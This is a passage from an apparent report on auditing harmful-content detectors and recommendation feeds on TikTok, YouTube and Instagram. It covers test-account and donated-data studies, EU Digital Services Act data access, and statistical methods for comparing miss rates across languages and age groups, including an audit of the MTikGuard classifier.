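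The decisions also don't show which system failed, since a person may have reviewed the post after a user reported it. Most of these posts won't appear in the platform's own count of confirmed misses, C, because C includes only posts that the platform removes. The Centre knows of only a handful of cases among the three organisations' disputes in which a platform carried out the decision.

Such cases are most useful to an auditor as a guide to where to sample. The Slovak group's disputes mostly concerned Slovak-language hate speech against Roma, LGBTQI+ people, migrants and religious minorities. With access to the platform's data, an auditor could treat unflagged Slovak posts as a separate stratum, search it for posts worded like the disputed ones, and draw random samples from both the matches and the rest of the stratum. The auditor could then estimate how much Slovak hate speech the detector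 misses, which the 84% does not measure.

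## Measuring what recommendation systems show to different users

A random sample of unflagged posts shows how many harmful posts a detector missed, but not who saw them. That depends largely on the recommendation system, which predicts what will keep each user watching and fills their feed with it. If the detector misses a harmful post, the system may promote it as it would any other post, possibly to the people it is most likely to hurt. For example, a video that glamorises starvation may hold the attention of teenagers who already worry about their weight.

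### From misses to views

In this invented example, a platform receives 1,000 harmful posts about gambling and 1,000 about dangerous diets, and its detector misses 100 of each. The false negative rate is 10% for both topics. But the missed gambling posts average 50 views each, or 5,000 in total, while the missed diet posts average 500 views each, or 50,000 in total.

An auditor can weight the FNR by views:

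view-weighted FNR = views of missed posts / (views of missed posts + views the caught posts would have had)

Blocked posts get no views, so the auditor has to estimate the last term, perhaps from how the same authors' earlier posts did. If the auditor used only actual views, the result would be 100% for any detector that blocked everything it caught.

If the caught diet posts would have averaged 100 views, the view-weighted FNR for diets is 50,000 out of 140,000, or 36%, which means that the detector tends to miss the posts that spread furthest. If they would have averaged 500 views, it is only 10%, although users still saw 50,000 harmful diet posts. So the auditor also needs to measure exposure directly, for each audience group:

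harmful exposure per user = views of harmful posts by the group / number of users in the group

If 10,000 teenagers account for 30,000 of the views of harmful diet posts in a month and 90,000 adults account for the other 20,000, the average is 3 views per teenager and 0.22 per adult. Part of that gap may come from time spent on the app. If the average teenager views 3,000 posts a month and the average adult 500, harmful diet posts make up 0.1% of what teenagers see and 0.04% of what adults see. These percentages are the prevalence for each audience. Averages can also hide a badly affected minority, since 1,000 of the teenagers might have seen 30 of these posts each and the rest none, so it helps to report how many users saw more than some fixed number.

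### Choice, ranking and detection

One group may see more harmful posts than another because its members look for them, because the recommendation system ranks them higher for that group, or because the detector misses more of them. For missed posts, an auditor can separate the detector's part from the other two:

harmful exposure per user = harmful posts × FNR × average views per missed post / users

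Here, the posts are those circulating in the group, and the views are those by its members. Suppose two language communities each have 100,000 users and 1,000 harmful posts. In the first, the false negative rate (FNR) is 10% and a missed post averages 500 views, so exposure is 0.5 views per user. In the second, the FNR is 20% and a missed post averages 750 views, so exposure is 1.5 views per user. Exposure is three times as high in the second community because the detector misses twice as many harmful posts and each missed post averages 1.5 times as many views.

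Those extra views could come from user choice or from ranking, which are hard to separate because the system learns from what people watch. A practical test is whether it shows different things to two people who behave identically. Some designs can answer that, and others can't:

| Design | Separates choice from ranking? | Identifies detection failures? |
|---|---|---|
| **Scripted test accounts** | Yes, because the auditor controls the behaviour | Rarely, because the auditor can't see what the detector flagged |
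| **Data donated by users** | Partly, if the data show how the user reached each post | Rarely, for the same reason |
| **User surveys** | No | No |
| **Platform logs** | Partly | Yes, if they include the detector's decisions |
| **Platform experiments** | Yes, if only the ranking changes | Yes, if only the detector changes |

### Test accounts that differ in age

In a test-account audit, the auditor registers accounts that differ in one trait, such as stated age, and follows the same script with each. The auditor then records what the platform recommends to each account, has people or a model label it, and compares the share of harmful recommendations across accounts.

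In *Protecting Young Users on Social Media*, Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025) registered accounts as 13 or 18 years old on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. They scrolled through 300 short videos on each account, watching the English ones for about 20 seconds and skipping the rest. On some TikTok and YouTube accounts, they also ran searches while scrolling. Human annotators assessed 3,000 videos in all.

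The platforms generally showed the younger accounts a larger share of harmful videos. With scrolling alone, 15% of the videos YouTube showed to 13-year-olds were harmful, compared with 8.17% for 18-year-olds. On TikTok, the figures were 7.83% and 5.67%. On Instagram, 5% of the videos shown to the younger account contained hate speech, compared with about 1.8% for the older one.

These gaps are less reliable than they look. The paper describes only one account for most combinations of platform, age and browsing mode, and each researcher handled a separate set of accounts, so one strict researcher could create an apparent age gap. (The published rates may combine several runs, since 8.17% of 300 videos is 24.5, which isn't a whole number.) On YouTube, the researchers also gave the child accounts the least restrictive parental settings. Most of the harmful videos were low severity, a category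 that included a comedian's jokes about political revolutions, so many probably broke no rule and weren't detection failures.

*Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared ten accounts registered as age 13 with ten registered as just over 18, all in Italy. Each account viewed 88 videos a day for four days. GPT-4o, judging the videos from their written descriptions, rated 2.3% as harmful for the median youth account and 3.4% for the median adult account. Two of the youth accounts were far above the median, at about 14% and 25%, so results from a single account can be misleading. When the researchers searched for harm-related terms, the shares were almost identical, at 27.9% for youth accounts and 28.4% for adult accounts.

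Xue and colleagues concluded that age made little difference, but native speakers who checked 50 videos from each age group for the study found 15 harmful ones in the youth sample and 26 in the adult sample. Only 59% of the videos that GPT-4o had marked as harmful actually were. The model's mistakes may therefore have hidden a real difference between the age groups, one we would expect if TikTok's protections for minors were partly working.

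Together, the two audits are good evidence that registering as a child doesn't keep harmful videos out of a feed, but weak evidence that children see more of them than adults. Xue and colleagues also found that TikTok sometimes blocked youth accounts from searching for "alcohol" in English but still returned results for the Italian "alcol".

An audit can vary several traits at once. *Catching Dark Signals in Algorithms* (2025) analyses a dataset from 396 profiles on three platforms. The profiles combined three kinds of user (an 8-year-old, a 16-year-old and a 16-year-old who was struggling mentally) with two genders and two races, which makes it possible to compare intersections such as struggling Black girls. The platforms recommended the videos in April and May 2023, but the researchers didn't download them until October, when 182 of the 4,492 short videos were no longer retrievable. If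 platforms had removed some of those for breaking the rules, the remaining videos would understate how much rule-breaking content the profiles saw. Saving each video on the day it is recommended avoids this problem.

### The same script in three countries

Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, compared countries as well as ages. They set up three accounts for each of four ages in France, Italy and Sweden, collected 36,971 videos, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label a sample from eight still frames and the accompanying text. These are the harmful shares for two of the ages when the accounts only scrolled:

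| | France | Italy | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age 13** | 24.5% | 27.9% | 23.7% |
| **Age 19** | 22.5% | 48.6% | 38.4% |

The 27.9% for Italian 13-year-olds is about twelve times the median that Xue and colleagues reported for the same age, country and platform. The audits used different dates and scripts, but the labelling probably explains much of the difference, because a model that reads only descriptions misses anything harmful in the pictures. Rates from different audits are therefore hard to compare.

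Labelling errors can distort comparisons within an audit too. Gemini's labels agreed modestly with those of native speakers overall (a kappa of 0.42), and agreement was better for Italian accounts than for French or Swedish ones. After Saffari and Pierri corrected their overall rates for errors in each country, Italy still had the highest rate at ages 13, 16 and 19, but at age 40 France's rate rose above Italy's, at about 49% compared with 38%.

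Saffari and Pierri also narrowed down why Italian accounts saw more harmful videos. Among videos that also appeared in other countries, the harmful share was 19.2% in Italy, no higher than in France or Sweden, but it rose to 41.7% among videos that appeared only in Italy. This makes it less likely that TikTok was simply ranking harmful videos higher for Italians. Perhaps Italian creators post more of this material, much of which was sexually suggestive, or perhaps TikTok catches less of it. Saffari and Pierri say outsiders can't tell which. The number of moderators alone doesn't explain the difference well, since TikTok had about 396 for Italian and 98 for Swedish.

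Separating videos that TikTok restricts to adults from those it bans for everyone reveals two age results that an overall harmful share would have hidden. In Sweden, adult-only material made up 8.6% of what the 13-year-old accounts saw while scrolling and 24.5% of what the 40-year-old accounts saw, so age filtering seems to have had some effect. But banned material made up 15.1% of the Swedish 13-year-old accounts' feeds, the highest share in the audit.

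In a second round, each account scrolled, searched for terms such as "casino" and "underwear" in the local language, and scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful, and the share of harmful videos in the feed then returned to roughly its earlier level. A user's choice of search terms explains why such searches find more harmful videos, but not why 24% to 35% of the results shown to 13-year-olds were adult-only material. An age filter should work whatever a child types. Either TikTok hadn't recognised these videos as adult-only, which would be a detection failure, or it had recognised them and showed them anyway.

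### Changing behaviour instead of age

To find out how strongly a recommendation system responds to choice, an auditor can keep the accounts the same and change what they do. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts in the United States for a week and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, half searched for phrases expressing distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half searched for help. After that, a language model watched the feed and controlled how long each account stayed on a video:

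- Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for 25 seconds longer than others, and these videos came to fill about 45% of their feeds.
- Avoidant accounts skipped mental-health videos and watched the rest for longer. Their share was 11% to 13%.
- Passive accounts watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds, and their share was about 16% to 20%.

The accounts never liked a video or followed anyone, so the difference of about four to one came from watching time alone. The wording of the first search mostly affected the mix of supportive and potentially harmful videos. Among engaged accounts, supportive videos outnumbered potentially harmful ones for those that had searched for help, but not for those that had expressed distress, which got more potentially harmful videos. Avoiding the topic reduced the number of harmful videos but left their share of the mental-health videos about the same. The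 results on harmful videos are less certain than those on the topic as a whole, because the model that labelled them had an F1 of only about 65% for harm.

An audit could combine the two designs by varying both age and behaviour. If lingering on diet videos raised the share of harmful content from 4% to 12% for accounts registered as 16, but only from 4% to 6% for accounts registered as 40, user choice couldn't explain the difference, because both groups of accounts would have behaved identically. The auditor would still have to check whether an age filter or a difference in ranking caused it.

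### Do test accounts behave like people?

Platforms can fairly object that no real person uses an app the way these accounts do. The accounts in the three-country audit moved on after only half a second to a second. They ran in a web browser, connected through a VPN to appear in the right country, and had no friends on the platform. TikTok may also have treated them differently because of its defences against fake accounts, an effect Saffari and Pierri couldn't measure.

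This is a strong objection to using such an audit to estimate how much harmful content real teenagers see. Saffari and Pierri suggest reading their results as an upper bound on what the algorithm can serve under simple rules. Even that bound seems doubtful for real users, because someone who lingers on harmful videos could, like the engaged accounts, see more of them than an account that barely watches anything.

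The objection that scripted accounts behave unnaturally is weaker against comparisons between accounts. If a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old account behave in the same unnatural way, that behaviour alone can't explain why their feeds differ. It could still exaggerate the difference, since a system that knows little about a user may rely more heavily on age and country than it would after months of use. Realistic scripts help. Xue and colleagues based their session lengths on studies of how long people use TikTok, and Jamie and colleagues let their accounts react to what was on screen. Running some accounts for months would also help.

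The content a test account receives also depends on the age given at registration. A 12-year-old who claims to be 18 gets whatever the platform shows adults, so a test account registered as 13 won't reveal what that child sees. Auditors need data from real users to find out.

### Donated data and surveys

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of videos that YouTube users regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Findings* reports that 37,380 volunteers flagged 3,362 videos, from 91 countries, between July 2020 and May 2021. According to Daily Dot, 71% of the reports were about videos that YouTube had recommended, and volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended video than one they had searched for.

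Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* found that the rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English isn't the primary language, and was particularly high in Brazil, Germany and France. Based on YouTube's own statements, the report suggests one possible reason is that YouTube focused first on English-speaking countries when it changed its policies to recommend less borderline content.

The country gap was a good reason to investigate further, but it isn't a gap in FNR, because people can regret a video that breaks no rule. There was only about one report for every eleven volunteers, so a few who reported often could have raised a country's rate. Brazilian volunteers may also have differed from American ones in more than language. The higher rate for recommended videos suggests that ranking contributed to regret beyond the effect of users' own choices, although people may also be slower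 to regret videos they searched for. The data are now more than five years old and don't describe YouTube today.

In a better design, volunteers would donate records of everything the platform showed them, and annotators would label a random sample. The measured exposure then wouldn't depend on who chooses to report. Volunteers would still differ from other users, and the auditor still couldn't see what the detector had blocked.

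Surveys reach people who would never install a browser extension. Eltaher and colleagues cite one by the Children's Commissioner for England, in which nearly 45% of children aged 8 to 17 said they had encountered harmful content on social media. That figure doesn't show how often they encountered it, or whether the platform had recommended it. A review of Instagram's accounts for teenagers, reported by TribLive, recommended that Meta ask children about the "frequency, intensity, and severity" of the sensitive content it recommends to them. Better questions would help, but people forget most of what they scroll past and disagree about what counts as harmful. Surveys are more useful when the auditor can link each person's answers to what they saw.

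### Meta's study of vulnerable teenagers

Meta measured what Instagram showed to different teenagers in an internal study, which Reuters made public in *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025). Deccan Chronicle carried the full article under the same headline. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed samples of what those teenagers had seen over three months.

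For the 223 users who often felt bad about their bodies, 10.5% of what they saw was "eating disorder adjacent", such as posts that judged body types or prominently displayed parts of the body, compared with 3.3% for the others. With other sensitive material included, such as risky behaviour and suffering, the shares were 27% and 13.6%.

The study also found that Meta's existing screening tools couldn't detect 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. This isn't an FNR for Instagram's rules, because the rules allowed these posts and Meta had built the tools to catch violations. But the tools would be almost useless for keeping such posts out of teenagers' recommendations. Meta had only recently begun work on an algorithm for this kind of material.

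Poor detection can explain why the posts were available to recommend, but probably not why one group saw three times as many, since any post the tools missed was available to both groups. If a new detector removed half of these posts at random, the shares would fall to about 5.5% and 1.7%, but the vulnerable teenagers would still see about three times as many.

The threefold gap must therefore come mainly from choice, ranking or both. Meta's researchers wrote that they couldn't establish the direction of causation, since teenagers who felt bad about their bodies might have been looking for these posts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content, and pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from search. The TikTok experiment suggests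 both explanations could be partly right, since teenagers who never search for diets may still linger on a post about them, and the feed may then show them more.

Meta said the research showed its commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows to teenagers on Instagram. An outsider would need data on what teenagers were shown to check the reduction and to see whether it reached the most vulnerable of them.

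### Data access under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data from platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as posts. Paragraph 4 covers non-public data, which include exposure logs and moderation records, according to *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026).

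An auditor could request a random sample of the posts that users in each age band and language saw. For each view, the auditor would also need to know whether the post came from a search, a followed account or a recommendation, and what the detector had decided about it. With an additional sample of the harmful posts that the detector blocked, the auditor could calculate both exposure and the false negative rate (FNR).

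Past experiments would be even more useful. Platforms constantly test changes on randomly chosen users, and researchers have asked for the results, as Bruns (2026) notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, in an account of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. For example, a platform might have turned off personalised ranking for a random tenth of its users. If vulnerable teenagers saw three times as many harmful posts as others with personalisation on, but equally many with it off, personalised ranking would be necessary to produce the gap. If the gap remained, the auditor would look at searches and followed accounts instead. A test that changed only the detector could show how much exposure better detection would prevent.

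European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the procedure for non-public data:

1. A researcher at a research institution applies through an online portal, which opened in late October 2025. The project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to minors or discrimination, or how well a platform is reducing one.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.
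3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request that specifies how the researcher will get the data, for instance in a secure environment that the data can't leave.
4. The platform can ask for changes, for example because the data don't exist, but commercial interests aren't an automatic reason to refuse.

So far, the procedure has produced very little data. In a 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran summarised, 103 researchers planned to make 602 requests within a year. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns reported in mid-September that regulators hadn't approved any.

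*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an early application for TikTok data that was rejected. The team had asked for data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and TikTok's internal enforcement guidelines. The application failed on five of seven criteria. For example, the team hadn't justified the data and time periods well enough, and had submitted its proof of employment in a language that the Irish regulator doesn't officially use. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

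Public data are easier to get. *Open Sesame?* (Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, 2026) reports that TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). But public posts and view counts generally don't show who the viewers were, so they can't replace exposure logs for comparing audience groups.

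Researchers outside the EU can apply too, but only to study risks within it. That won't help anyone who wants to check whether a safety measure works in Britain. Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that the British government expects Meta to extend to the UK new protections that the company has agreed to introduce for American teenagers.

Even if regulators start approving requests, auditors will need a way to check the data that platforms supply. Klinger and colleagues recommend using donated data for this. If a few hundred volunteers recorded everything in their feeds for a week and agreed to let the platform release their logs for the same week, an auditor could compare the two and see whether any harmful posts were missing from the logs.

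## Telling a real gap from chance and finding its source

Suppose a detector misses 5 of 50 harmful posts in one language and 10 of 50 in another. The false negative rates are 10% and 20%, but a different random sample could easily have produced 14% and 16%. Before anyone repairs the detector, the auditor should check whether chance could explain the gap. The answer depends mostly on how many harmful posts the audit contains.

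Only harmful posts count toward the sample size for a false negative rate. An auditor who labels 5,000 posts in each language at a base rate of 1% will find about 50 harmful ones in each, so the sample size for each language's false negative rate is about 50.

### An interval around each rate

Auditors calculate a 95% confidence interval in such a way that it contains the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice when misses are few:

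limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here, p is the measured FNR, n is the number of harmful posts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the example, the interval is 4% to 21% for the first language and 11% to 33% for the second.

The more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), can produce a negative lower limit, according to *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. For 2 misses in 50 posts it gives −1% to 9%, while the Wilson interval is 1% to 13%. When there are no misses, the familiar formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the auditor were certain. The rule of three, described in *Missing data as data*, is a quick alternative for that case. If an event never occurs in n observations, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. A detector that misses none of 60 harmful posts could therefore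 still have an FNR of 5%.

These formulas assume that the auditor drew the posts independently and with equal probability. If 30 of the 50 posts are copies of one meme, the detector will probably catch all of them or none, so the sample provides little more information than 21 independent posts would. A sample that deliberately includes more borderline posts needs an interval that accounts for the unequal probabilities.

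Two groups' miss rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. If a system misses 20 of 200 posts from one group and 36 of 200 from another, the intervals are 7% to 15% and 13% to 24%, but the difference is significant when tested directly.

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test compares two groups directly and works with small counts. For the 5 and 10 misses above, the steps are:

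1. Pool the results, which gives 15 misses among 100 harmful posts.
2. Assume that language makes no difference, so that the 15 misses could have fallen on any of the 100 posts.
3. Calculate the probability that k of the misses fall in the second language. This is C(50, k) × C(50, 15 − k) / C(100, 15), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.
4. Add up the probabilities of the observed split and of every split that is no more likely.

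Each language would get 10 or more of the 15 misses by chance about 13% of the time. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of 0.26. Researchers usually call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't. With four times as many posts and the same rates (20 misses in 200 and 40 in 200), the p-value would be about 0.008.

### How many harmful posts an audit needs

An auditor can avoid an inconclusive result by calculating beforehand how many posts the test needs. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a gap of a given size if the gap exists, and 80% is a common target. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a general formula. For two FNRs, a and b, and equal numbers of harmful posts, it becomes:

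harmful posts per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. By this formula, telling 10% from 20% takes 196 harmful posts per group. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a table from the Cambridge research unit MRC CBU, gives 201. Fisher's test is more conservative and needs about 220. With only 50 posts per group, it would detect this gap about a fifth of the time. Telling 10% from 15% takes 680 to 690 harmful posts per group, depending on the version of the formula.

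If 1% of posts are harmful, an auditor would need to draw about 20,000 random posts from each group to find 200 harmful ones, and detecting the smaller gap would require almost 70,000.

Singh and colleagues recommend dividing the posts in proportion to how variable each group's estimate is, which can be more efficient than taking equal samples. An FNR estimate is more variable in a group with a low base rate. Suppose 10% of the posts in group A and 2% of those in group B are harmful, and the expected FNRs are 10% and 20%. The best division is about 2,800 posts from A and 8,400 from B, or 11,200 in all. Equal samples would require about 14,000 posts in all for the same precision. The auditor can take the expected rates from an earlier audit or a small pilot.

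The formula also allows for a tolerance. If the auditor wants to show that a gap exceeds 5 percentage points rather than zero, a true gap of 10 points is only 5 points above the tolerance, so the audit needs four times as many posts, or about 785 harmful ones per group.

### Comparing many groups

An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant gap even if the detector works equally well for every group. Testing only the largest gap doesn't avoid the problem, because the auditor had to compare all the gaps to find the largest.

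Holm's correction limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Here are four invented comparisons with English:

| | p-value | Limit | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language 1** | 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | Yes |
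| **Language 2** | 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Yes |
| **Language 3** | 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | No |
| **Language 4** | 0.200 | Not tested | No |

Language 3 would have counted as significant on its own. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which uses 0.0125 throughout, would also have rejected language 2.

Corrections for multiple comparisons become very strict when there are dozens of groups. Groups also often overlap, so an attack on Muslim women counts towards the results for women, for Muslims and for Muslim women. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, deal with this by separating flagging, which picks out groups that a model may serve badly, from certifying, which guarantees that a group's results are acceptable. They argue that a false certificate is worse than a false flag. That seems right for moderation too, because a false certificate can leave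 people unprotected, while a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation.

When flagging groups, the auditor limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. With a limit of 10% and four groups, the auditor compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with thresholds of 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10. The auditor then finds the largest p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and flags that group and every group with a smaller p-value. In the table, this would flag the first three languages.

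To certify the groups' error rates, an auditor needs limits that hold for all groups at once. The auditor resamples the audit's posts with replacement, recalculates each group's error rate, and rescales the changes so that the smallest groups don't dominate. Recording the largest rescaled change and repeating the process hundreds of times shows how wide the limits must be.

Cherian and Candès tried flagging on COMPAS reoffending scores for 6,781 people, using about 50 combinations of race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 points above average and flagged nearly every group of people under 25. A comparison by race alone would have missed this pattern.

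If there are too many possible groups to list, an auditor could split the data in two, search one half for patterns, such as unusually many misses among short posts in a certain dialect, and test them on the other half. Testing a pattern on the same posts in which it was found would make it look stronger than it is.

Large gaps are especially suspect when they come from small groups. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, the largest gaps appeared between groups defined by two traits, such as race and insurance. *KAISEN* does not present these gaps as findings, because the smallest groups had only 30 to 45 patients and the audit had no planned test for these comparisons.

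### What a non-significant result doesn't show

A gap can fail to reach significance because the detector treats the groups alike, or because the audit was too small. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, recommend equivalence testing to tell these apart. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. In practice, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

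In these invented examples, the margin is 5 points either way:

| Harmful posts per group | Misses | Gap | 90% interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 10 and 11 | 1 point | −6.1 to 8.1 points | Inconclusive |
| **1,000** | 100 and 110 | 1 point | −1.3 to 3.3 points | No gap as large as 5 points |
| **10,000** | 1,000 and 1,200 | 2 points | 1.3 to 2.7 points | A real gap, but smaller than 5 points |

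The gaps in the first two audits are the same size and neither is statistically significant, but only the second audit is evidence that the detector treats the groups similarly.

If a platform can pass an audit by finding no significant gap, it has a reason to label as few posts as possible. Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the hypotheses, so that they assume the system is unfair unless the data show otherwise. With this test, if the true FNR is 10% in both groups, a platform would need about 620 harmful posts per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5 points.

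Tomek and colleagues say that there is no universal rule for choosing the margin, but that researchers should justify it and state it prominently. An auditor should also fix it before seeing the results. A margin of 5 percentage points may be reasonable when both FNRs are around 40%, but it would be far too wide when they are around 2%, because a detector could miss attacks on one group at three times the rate of the other and still pass.

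### Groups with very few harmful posts

Some groups will never have 200 harmful posts in an audit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the test according to the group's size. For an FNR, the auditor counts the misses and catches inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, an ordinary large-sample test is adequate. Otherwise, the auditor uses a Bayesian method that generates thousands of pairs of FNRs that are plausible given the counts, calculates the gap for each pair and takes the middle 95% of the gaps. If that range excludes zero, the gap counts as significant.

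If a fixed limit is used, such as treating any gap above 10 points as unfair, the result can change with how the data is split. When Ferrara and colleagues split the COMPAS data at random 20 times, a fixed limit indicated unfairness towards one small group in about half of the splits. Their own test gave the same result each time.

Even so, some groups are too small for any test. The calculations by Ferrara and colleagues, applied to misses, imply that if a detector misses 30% of harmful posts overall, it must miss at least 6 of 10 attacks on a small group for the gap to be significant. If it misses 90% overall, a group with fewer than 35 harmful posts can't show a significantly higher FNR even if the detector misses every one. The Bayesian method also depends on its starting assumptions when data are scarce. Its default settings give a group with three harmful posts and no misses an estimated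 FNR of 20%.

Partial pooling is another option, which combines each small language's result with those of other languages. A simple version is:

pooled FNR = (misses + C × average FNR) / (harmful posts + C)

C determines how far each estimate moves toward the average, and should be smaller if the languages differ a lot. Suppose the average FNR is 20% and C is 30. A language with 4 misses in 8 posts and one with 200 misses in 400 posts both have a raw FNR of 50%, but the first has a pooled FNR of 26% and the second 48%.

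More elaborate versions use regression to estimate how traits such as language or topic affect performance. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports that such a method can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian models may be more accurate than raw rates but argues that they don't permit the same statistical and ethical evaluation as confidence intervals.

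Pooling can hide the failure the auditor is looking for, which is its main danger in this kind of audit. If the detector misses half of the harmful posts in the language with eight examples, the pooled figure of 26% is badly wrong. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more posts, but the auditor should always print the raw counts beside them. It also makes sense to pool a language with others that the detector handles similarly, perhaps because they share a script, rather than with English.

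### The MTikGuard audit

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, used several of these methods to audit MTikGuard, a classifier that other researchers, not TikTok, built to protect children on the platform. One part of MTikGuard analyses video frames, and another processes a single block of text that combines a transcript of the speech with any words on the screen. MTikGuard then labels the clip as safe or as one of three kinds of harmful content.

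They tested it on 790 clips, grouped by the language that their software detected. The published rates imply the numbers of errors below:

| | Vietnamese | English | Undetected language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clips** | 482 | 234 | 74 |
| **Harmful clips** | 340 | 188 | 62 |
| **Misses** | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| **FNR** | 4.71% | 2.13% | 0% |
| **95% Wilson interval for the FNR** | 2.9% to 7.5% | 0.8% to 5.3% | 0% to 5.8% |
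| **Harmless clips** | 142 | 46 | 12 |
| **Wrongful flags** | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| **FPR** | 9.86% | 8.70% | 16.67% |

The FNR is 4.71% for Vietnamese and 2.13% for English, but Subasi and Chudziak found no significant gap between any two groups, even before Holm's correction. The audit was too small to show that the languages are equal either. Telling these two rates apart would take about 775 harmful clips in each language, according to the sample-size formula.

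The largest gap in false positive rate (FPR), 8 points between English clips and clips with no detected language, is based on only 58 harmless clips, six of which were wrongly flagged. In a simulation, the test had about 11% power. Its power would have reached 80% only if the FPR for clips with no detected language had been around 45% to 50%.

Subasi and Chudziak then looked for differences earlier in the process by removing the speech, the on-screen text or the video and running the classifier again. Removing the speech or the on-screen text hardly changed the error rates. Without video, both gaps disappeared, but only because the classifier flagged every clip. Equal error rates in such experiments can therefore result from breaking the detector completely.

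They also trained a simple model to predict a clip's language group from the classifier's internal data. It did far better than chance with the text data and no better than chance with the video data. It isn't surprising that a multilingual text model records the language, and this doesn't show that the classifier treats any language worse.

The clearest difference was in how much text reached the classifier. Language models split text into whole words or fragments, and MTikGuard discards everything after the first 64 of these pieces. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip. This difference was narrowly significant after correction (p = 0.042).

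Subasi and Chudziak attribute the loss to the software splitting Vietnamese into 6.9% more pieces per character. That seems too little to explain all of it, because a clip that keeps 57.4% of its text has about a third more pieces than one that keeps 76.2% (about 111 versus 84). Vietnamese clips may also have contained more text. They report that the amount was the same in both languages, but their test only failed to find a significant difference (p = 0.18).

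The audit didn't show that the lost text changed any decisions, because Subasi and Chudziak didn't retrain the classifier with a higher limit. Clips in the undetected group lost the most text but had no misses, which is some evidence against a simple link between lost text and misses. Subasi and Chudziak also had to rebuild the system from the public videos because the original developers never released their processed data, so the original may behave differently.

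Other languages could lose far more text. Subasi and Chudziak cite research in which the same content took up to 15 times as many pieces in one language as in another, depending on the software. If an English post takes 50 pieces and its translation takes 250, a limit of 64 keeps all of the English post but only about a quarter of the translation, so a threat at the end of the translation would never reach the detector.

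### Finding the source of a gap

Once a gap is large enough to matter and chance can't explain it, the auditor can look for its source by changing one thing at a time and rerunning the same posts. The input is a sensible place to start, because lost text can make a good model look badly trained and is usually easy to fix.

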